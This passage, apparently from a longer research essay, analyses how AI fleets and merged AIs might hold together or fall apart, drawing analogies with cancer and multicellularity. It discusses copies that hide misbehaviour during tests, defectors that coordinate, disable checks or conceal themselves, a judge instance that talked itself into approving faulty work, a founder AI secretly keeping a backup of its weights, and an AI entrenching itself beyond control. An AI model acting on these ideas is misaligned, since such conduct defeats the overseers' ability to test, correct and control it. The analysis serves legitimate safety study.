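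Testing can also favour deceptive copies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that if operators shut down AIs that misbehave in tests, those that hide their selfishness will tend to become more common. Volkswagen similarly hid its cars' emissions with software that changed how the engine ran during tests. Resetting copies to one saved state weakens this effect, because new copies are made from that state and not from a copy that fooled its testers. The danger is greater where operators build new versions from the copies that perform best.

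Copies that check each other may be too forgiving. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude praised its own mediocre work, so they gave the judging to a separate instance. In early runs, this instance found real faults, then talked itself into approving the work anyway. The engineers had to rewrite its instructions several times before it was reasonably strict. The full system, with one agent to plan, one to build and one to judge, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a working game and the single agent did not. It would be harder for an instance to judge whether another was disloyal than whether a game worked.

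Finnveden and colleagues add that frequent resets and some of these tests would be seriously wrong if done to human minds, and that AIs may also deserve moral consideration.

### How many defectors would remain?

A small model shows how resets, tests and removals work together. Let H be the number of loyal instances and U the number of defectors. In each step, every loyal instance leaves a loyal instances on average and also produces c defectors. Every defector leaves b defectors, after removals. So

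H(t+1) = aH(t)

U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the ratio of defectors to loyal instances, r = U/H:

r(t+1) = [b r(t) + c] / a.

If b is below a, this ratio settles where r(t+1) equals r(t), which is at

r = c / (a − b).

Suppose the loyal instances grow by 10% a step, so a is 1.1. Each produces a defector once in a thousand steps, so c is 0.001, and removals keep b at 0.5. The ratio then settles at 0.001/0.6, or one defector for every 600 loyal instances. It settles quickly, because its distance from the final value shrinks by more than half each step. If b is above a, the ratio keeps growing until nearly all instances are defectors.

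| b | What happens when a = 1.1 and c = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | One defector per 850 loyal instances |
| 0.5 | One per 600 |
| 1.0 | One per 100 |
| 1.09 | One per 10 |
| 1.2 | Defectors outnumber loyal instances after 54 steps |

Nunney distinguishes between suppression, which prevents cancers, and policing, which removes them after they arise. In the model, suppression lowers c and policing lowers b. Halving c always halves the final ratio. Halving b from 1.0 to 0.5 cuts the ratio to a sixth of its value, but halving b again cuts the ratio by less than a third. A fleet therefore gains most from better policing until its policing is strong, after which it gains more from better testing of the saved state.

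The amount of policing needed depends on how fast defectors multiply. If each defector would leave g defectors without any checks, and the checks remove a fraction q of them, then each leaves b = g(1 − q) on average. Defectors that multiply no faster than loyal instances (g ≤ 1) can't take over as long as the checks remove some of them. If defectors multiply twice as fast (g = 2), the checks have to remove more than half of them in every step to prevent a takeover, and 75% to hold b at 0.5.

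The equations also leave out the loss of loyal instances removed by mistake. If a check wrongly flags 1% of loyal instances, it will flag six of every 600, when there is only about one real defector to find. Deleting those six as well would lower a from 1.1 to 1.089, and after 50 steps the fleet would be about 40% smaller than without false alarms.

There is some evidence of a similar balance inside single conversations. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models drifted from a stronger reference model that kept to the original goal. The gap levelled off instead of growing steadily, and reminders of the goal reduced it. For one Llama model, they lowered the estimated level at which the gap settled from 20.4 to 17.6 on the paper's scale. But the conversations were short, with only eight turns in one of the two tasks, and the study measured a model's average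 drift, not the number of defectors in a fleet.

The model's biggest omission is coordination. It treats b as fixed, so each of a thousand defectors is as easy to remove as a lone one. But defectors might warn each other or disable the checks, which would raise b as their number grew. A larger fleet would have more defectors even if the ratio of defectors to loyal instances stayed the same. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a group of agents needed about 463 members before it could grow. At one defector per 600 loyal instances, a fleet with about 278,000 loyal instances would contain that many.

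Concealment is also left out. Suppose one in a thousand new defectors is of a kind that checks never catch, and each defector of this kind leaves an average of 1.15 defectors per step. They would be so rare at first that the overall ratio would look stable. After about 100 steps, they would outnumber all the other defectors combined, and their share would keep rising.

The equations also assume that loyal instances go wrong independently. A flaw they all shared could turn most of H into U in a single step, and the earlier ratio would not have predicted it. Defectors that convert loyal instances through shared notes would in effect raise b, because each one would produce more defectors. The formula therefore describes undirected, tumour-like spread better than it describes a planned revolt.

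### Who supervises the supervisors?

The forum post *Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* imagines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that has taken over the world and wants to send agents to other planets and stars. Almost every attempt by an agent to overthrow it would fail, but there would be very many agents. Adding supervisors could make things worse. A supervisor has to be more capable than the agents it controls, and if it defects, it already commands a force of possible conspirators. If the central system does all the supervising, it has less capacity for anything else, and news of a distant revolt still can't reach it faster than light. The post suggests that such an AI might therefore choose to stay on one planet.

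One commenter replied that the AI could send out accurate copies of itself, which would share its goals. For simpler jobs, it could make trimmed-down copies, vet them thoroughly, and have them watch each other. It wouldn't need to catch every defector, because a failure would leave "one cancerous defector" in control of one solar system, surrounded by loyal ones.

The post's author answered that copies in different places would develop different interests and might persuade others to join them. Fighting would also draw resources away from internal discipline, which could encourage more revolts. The central system has to stop every revolt, because a single success is enough for the rebels.

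A single successful defection threatens the whole system only if the lost region can bring down others. Suppose there are 1,000 regions, and each has a 1% chance of defecting in a century. About ten will be lost, which is tolerable if the losses don't spread. If each lost region brings down half of another on average, the total rises to about 20. If each brings down more than one, the losses keep growing. The commenter's answer therefore works only if regions can defend themselves against lost neighbours, and neither side shows whether they could.

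Distance has less effect on a single planet. A signal can reach the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, while OpenAI's staff took hours to stop the agent that had reached the internet. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so help from Earth would arrive at least 8.4 years after a revolt began there. But the distance would also delay the rebels' messages and weapons.

Hendrycks suggests that AIs could supervise one another, banding together to stop any one of them from seizing control, much as people unite against a would-be dictator. This works only while no single AI is stronger than all the rest combined. It also teaches the AIs to cooperate, and they could later cooperate against the people they serve.

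### Can foresight replace rival bodies?

A tumour evolves as it grows, but Nunney points out that the body has only the defences it was born with. Those defences come from selection among whole animals, because animals that die of cancer before reproducing leave no descendants. This kind of selection works when the groups, here animals made up of cells, are separate, take in no unrelated newcomers and last a long time compared with their parts. As evidence, Nunney cites the fact that cancers are fairly rare until people are past the age of having children, when selection has little effect.

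An AI without rivals would not undergo this selection, so a larger one would resemble a tall person more than an elephant. A tall person has more cells than a short one but no extra defences. According to a combined analysis of 11 large studies that Nunney cites, each additional 10 centimetres of height is associated with about 10% more cancer in men and 14% more in women. Likewise, an AI that multiplied its instances a thousandfold would not gain better controls by growing, and controls that work at one size may fail at another. Nunney calculates that a single protective gene is enough only for tissues of up to about ten million cells, and only if those cells rarely divide once the tissue is fully grown.

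Planning could make up for some of this. Unlike a body, an AI could improve its defences during an outbreak. It could work out what had gone wrong in the first defector it caught and change every other instance within hours. It could also substitute for selection among bodies by running thousands of small test fleets with different controls, planting defectors in them and keeping the controls that worked best. Shulman proposed similar mass experiments on copies to find better ways of training them.

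Such experiments would mostly cover failures that somebody had thought of, whereas natural selection acted on whatever actually killed animals. Small fleets can also mislead, as small groups did in the word-choice experiments. An AI could learn from the failure of a test fleet, but it might not survive a failure of the whole system.

It is also unclear whether an AI without rivals would maintain its controls. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could use slow and wasteful checks without losing ground to a competitor. Shulman similarly feared that fierce competition would push groups of copies to adopt changes that raised output at some risk to their sanity or values.

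Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* suggests the opposite. Large software systems build up connections between their parts until they are easier to replace than to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. As outside threats weaken, governments can spend more energy on internal disputes. Hanson raises this as a question about world government, and his examples involve people and organisations that may decay for reasons that don't apply to AI. But in several of these examples, something new eventually replaces the old system, and an AI with no rivals would have to replace itself.

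A consolidated AI could restore some of the missing pressure to keep its controls working by dividing itself into separate fleets, comparing their records and replacing any fleet whose controls failed. The comparison would be most informative if each fleet had its own saved states, memories and supervisors, but having all of these would also make it easier for a fleet to leave the system.

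## Which design features would make consolidation easy or hard to reverse?

How easily a fleet could leave a consolidated AI depends on what the fleet could do by itself. Three hypothetical designs show the range. In each, the AI runs a region's ports, railways and warehouses.

In an alliance, three companies' AIs agree to run the network together and split the income. Each keeps its own weights, computers and bank account, and each ran part of the network alone before the agreement.

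In a fleet, one model has displaced the others, and a million instances of it do all the work. They run on the same weights, so any instance could take over any other's job if it had the right notes. Companies run most large models roughly this way today.

In an assembly, small specialised models divide the work. One plans, one searches the system's memory, one controls machinery and one deals with customers. None can do another's job, and they communicate in strings of numbers that no outside system can read.

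The table applies the six conditions for reversal to each design.

| Condition | Alliance | Fleet | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts keep the ability to live alone | Yes | Yes, if an instance can reach its weights | No |
| A place to live exists outside the whole | Yes, on each AI's own computers | Only if someone else supplies computers | Of little use to a part that can't work alone |
| Parts differ in ways that they pass on | Yes, from the start | Mainly in their notes | Yes, but mostly by job |
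| Leaving pays | Whenever a member expects to do better alone | Depends on what the instances want | Rarely |
| Restraints on the parts are weak | Fairly weak, mostly contracts | Strong while the host controls the computers | Matter less, since parts have nowhere to go |
| Few traits depend on the whole | Yes, at first | Yes, apart from shared memory | No |
| Likely result | Facultative | Facultative | Obligate |

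### Which entries decide the result?

An alliance lasts only while its members expect to gain from it. Suppose one member earns 100 a month inside the alliance, could earn 110 alone, and would pay a penalty of 500 for leaving. It does better by leaving if it expects the extra 10 a month to last more than 50 months. An alliance can also become harder to leave without anyone intending it. A member that stops planning its own train routes because another member does it better may lose the ability to run a railway by itself.

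A fleet is facultative, meaning its instances can work as a group or alone, because every instance runs on the full weights and can use any part of them. An instance that schedules trains in the morning can negotiate contracts in the afternoon if someone changes its instructions. Nearly every cell in a human body carries a full set of DNA, but a liver cell has much of it switched off and can't return to a single-celled life. In this respect, an instance is more like a slime-mould cell, which can live in a group or alone.

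An instance may still be unable to copy the weights it runs on, because the host controls the file and the computers. This restraint, rather than dependence, holds the fleet together. If it failed, many instances could leave at once without first having to evolve any new ability.

How hard an assembly is to reverse depends on which abilities its parts lack. In *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity*, Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues (2023) studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Their digital cells faced a trade-off between being productive and keeping their genetic information accurate. Groups often evolved a division of labour in which only some cells reproduced. A cell that went back to living alone faced the full trade-off again and tended to do badly. It could still reproduce, so specialisation made leaving a disadvantage but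 not impossible. A customer-service model that can't plan or remember would be worse off alone than these cells were.

### A merger built to come apart

Specialised parts can sometimes be separated cleanly. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from parts that different organisations can train separately and withdraw later. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of several sub-networks, called experts.

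Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model, adds one new expert, and trains only that expert and its router entry on private data. When organisations trained their experts without the frozen model, the experts drifted too far apart to merge well. Training with the frozen model teaches each expert to work alongside it, and therefore alongside other experts trained the same way. An operator can withdraw an expert by deleting it and its router entry, without retraining.

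Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven data sets, including news, computer code and mathematics. Across 31 tasks, the merged model scored 41% better on average than the public model alone.

An expert can't run by itself, because it lacks the layers that relate words to one another. But its owner also has the public model, and the two already worked together during training, so an owner who leaves still has a working model without the other owners' experts. With ordinary training, a developer has to decide once which data to include and can do little to remove the data's influence later.

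This is a merger of skills, though, and the experts have no goals of their own. Nobody in the tests tried to stop an expert from being removed, and an owner who withdraws one can't be sure that nobody else has kept a copy.

### Merging by adopting a joint goal

Two AIs could also merge their goals. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared their options with those of two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. He wrote that merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, since managers and employees don't always do what the owners want. He thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. An AI built to want what its creators want would presumably need less supervision than a company's staff.

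A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. If the founders' utility functions are U₁ and U₂, the joint AI could maximise

wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

where w is the weight that the founders agree to give the first one's goals. They could build the joint AI at a site that both monitor, transfer their computers and money to it in stages, and then shut down. Until the last stage, either founder could still back out with whatever it had not yet transferred. If both then delete their own weights, neither can.

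In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that such mergers could let AIs coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. He concluded that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on sharing the protection of those laws. He also concluded that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with one that doesn't. Changing an AI is one way for people to undo a bad merger, but Dai's argument implies that an AI that allows such changes would be at a disadvantage against AIs that can merge freely.

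The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions, in which case merging their goals might be no easier than merging two people's. It also compares reading another AI's source code to studying a person's brain scan. Two founders could still train a new AI on instructions they wrote together, but on this view neither could be confident about which goals it had learned.

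### Why might a founder regret the bargain?

Even if the joint AI did exactly what its founders agreed, one of them might later regret joining. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

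Suppose they fix the weights in advance, with w for Alice and 1 − w for Bob. Splitting the cake then scores 20 whatever w is. Giving it all to Alice scores 30w, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − w). The robot gives Bob the whole cake if w is below one-third, splits it if w is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if w is above two-thirds. Alice and Bob can't both get more than 20 under any fixed weights.

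Alice and Bob can both expect more by making a bet. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that an agreement must settle bets this way if it can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. The machine must judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights end up in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

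Over many observations, the weights can shift a long way. Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and one expects demand for shipping to rise on 60% of days while the other expects 40%. If demand rises on 14 of the next 20 days, the first AI's weight grows relative to the second's by a factor of

(0.6/0.4)¹⁴⁻⁶ ≈ 26.

The joint AI would then give about 96% of the weight to the first founder's goals. The second founder had thought there was less than a 1% chance of 14 or more such days, so the deal looked good to it when it agreed.

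Both kinds of bargain can therefore cause regret. Fixed weights make both parties miss a possible gain, while shifting weights leave the party whose predictions fail worse off than it would be outside the deal. Critch and Russell note in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that contracts with shifting weights could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. Their mathematics doesn't cover parties who keep some control over the machine.

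A right to leave would undo the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob can each leave with half the cake. Bob will leave if the cake looks red, and Alice will leave if it looks green, so each ends up with 20 in either case. They can expect the extra 7 only if neither can leave. Two AIs with different beliefs could therefore both want an irreversible merger when they agree to it.

The same result gives instances of a single model less reason to bind themselves to one another. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and copies that start with the same beliefs have little disagreement to bet on. AIs from different companies could also reduce the problem by pooling their evidence before they merge. They would still have to agree on the starting weights, which Critch's theorem doesn't determine. A machine that serves only Alice also counts as optimal in his sense, because any change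 that helped Bob would make her worse off. How much Bob can demand depends on how well he could do without the deal.

### What keeps a way back open?

A stored copy of an original AI costs little to keep and preserves its abilities exactly. But if only the merged AI can open the copy, it can use the copy to undo its own mistakes, while a founder can't use it to leave. A backup also goes out of date. If the merged AI gets 10% more done each year with the same computers, an original restored after five years would get about 38% less done on them than the merged AI.

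Giving each working part general ability avoids some of this loss, because the parts can keep learning and still do many jobs. But it costs more, so an operator who uses a large general model to read warehouse labels will be tempted to replace it with a small one. Each replacement may make sense by itself, but after enough of them, no part can run the network, and the fleet has become an assembly without anyone deciding that it should.

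Consolidation is easier to reverse if the parts have separate hardware, because each part can keep running after a split. If the members of an alliance move into one data centre to save money, each keeps its abilities but depends on whoever runs the building.

Shared memory also makes consolidation harder to reverse. Instances that leave without it keep their general skills but lose the customer records and the years of notes on which cranes jam in cold weather. Copying a memory is much easier than copying an organ, so an operator could make separation easier by giving each region an up-to-date copy. But a harmful tip would then be harder to erase, because the operator would have to find it in every copy.

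Encryption can hold a part in place without removing any of its abilities. An operator could encrypt the weights so that only approved computers can run them, which would make a copy of the file useless to an instance that took it. Unlike trimming, this is easy to reverse, because whoever has the key can release the part at once. Three founders could also divide the key so that any two of them can unlock the weights. No single founder could then leave with the weights, but two together could dissolve the merger.

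### Do parts become simpler?

Evolution has often removed the general abilities that would let parts leave. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) note in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that parts tend to become simpler and more dependent on each other as a major transition proceeds. Social insects with specialised castes, for example, have smaller brains. Among social mammals, closer kinship within groups goes with more division of labour and smaller brains. The researchers attribute this partly to simple parts being easier to control. Intelligent parts may be more useful, but their general intelligence can be wasteful or even threaten the group.

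*Autogenic transitions in individuality* adds that the partner that starts a merger may not end up in charge of it. By the same reasoning, if two AIs merged as equals, one founder's components could be doing all the planning years later, while the other's had become small tools.

AI parts might not follow the same pattern, because each worker ant has to grow and feed its own brain, while a developer pays to train a general model once and can then copy it almost for free. Each copy still costs money to run, so the pressure to simplify would be strongest on parts that repeat one easy job millions of times, and weak on parts that deal with new problems.

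### Could an AI entrench itself on purpose?

Ratcheting happens when traits that help members inside a group put them at a disadvantage if they leave. It is slow in evolution because it depends on chance. In the model by Libby and colleagues, only one reproduction in a thousand produces a useful mutation. An AI could delete the originals, trim its parts and change the keys in an afternoon. It could also do this for purposes that can't drive evolution, such as making a bet like Alice and Bob's binding or denying a future faction the means to leave.

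A founder AI that expects consolidation to be hard to reverse could hide a copy of its weights before it merges. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion could not store a spare set of its genes in this way. The other founder would find a hidden copy hard to rule out, because no inspection can prove that there isn't one somewhere. A founder that suspects its partner of keeping a backup has a reason to keep one too, so a promise to delete the originals would be a weak commitment.

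Large data centres are much harder to hide than files, so two AIs that wanted to commit to consolidation would probably do better to hand over their computers than to promise to delete their backups. If one of them secretly kept a backup, it would have no computers to run it on.

Designers can also plan ahead to keep a merger reversible. Shi and colleagues, for example, designed their experts so that owners could withdraw them. An AI that is unsure whether its joint goal is right, or whether its controls will work at a larger size, has a reason to do the same. It would lose some of the gains from binding agreements but could correct a mistake.

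### Could it restore what its parts had lost?

Unlike a mitochondrion, which can't recover the genes its ancestors had, an assembly that had stored its original general model could load it again and give it to any part. If the assembly had kept only the training data, it could train a new model, but that would take much longer and cost far more. A part might not need the assembly's records at all, since anyone can download a general model from a public site.

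A merger of AIs can be obligate even if someone outside it could reverse it, because the test is what a part can do for itself. The assembly's customer-service model can't plan, find the stored original or run it, and it would stop working if the central system failed. It is obligate in the same sense as a mitochondrion, which we wouldn't call facultative just because a future laboratory might be able to give it back its genes.

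The merger could still be undone as long as somebody had the stored data, enough computers and a reason to use them. It would become permanent only if every usable copy was lost, or if the AI controlled all of them and refused to release any. An AI with no rivals is the most likely to reach that position, because otherwise someone outside would probably have a comparable model. So the parts of an AI can be obligate even though the merger is reversible, and whether it stays reversible depends mostly on who controls the data and the computers.

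A restored original would not be the same as the part that merged. An AI restored from a ten-year-old backup would know nothing of the past ten years and might reject goals that its merged successor had come to hold. Restoring backups would be enough for people who only wanted several independent AIs again, but it would not separate the existing parts.

### Stability or adaptability

The designs that are hardest to break up may also be the slowest to adapt. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that an AI that learns from its own actions in a small, unchanging world tends to settle into repeating them, and then has nothing new to learn from. Other agents can prevent this by competing with it, copying it and changing the situations it faces. A group that simplifies its members to keep control of them probably loses some of this novelty. The argument draws on biology and existing AI systems rather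 than an experiment comparing such groups, but it is consistent with Hanson's view that an organisation made of brief copies of one mind would innovate less.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe human societies as a partial exception. People specialise and depend on one another, yet they keep their general intelligence and move between overlapping groups. Laws, reputations and pay give them reasons to cooperate. An alliance of AIs could work similarly, but its members would remain free to leave, as people are.

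An assembly avoids that risk, but it needs every kind of part, so it fails if any one kind does. Suppose it has ten kinds, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of failing in a way the others can't repair. The chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 10%. In a fleet, another instance could take over a failed instance's work, unless the fault lay in the weights they all share.

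Dependence doesn't prevent cancer-like defection either. A memory component that could never run outside its assembly could still gain resources within it, as a tumour does within a body, for instance by favouring notes that bring it more computing time.

A consolidated AI could try to combine the designs by using specialised parts for most of its work and keeping a few complete copies of a general model on separate computers. Like an animal's germline, these copies would keep the ability to start again, so the AI could use them to replace a failed part or undo a bad change. They would also be the obvious thing for a defecting part to steal, so the AI would have to guard them more closely than anything else.
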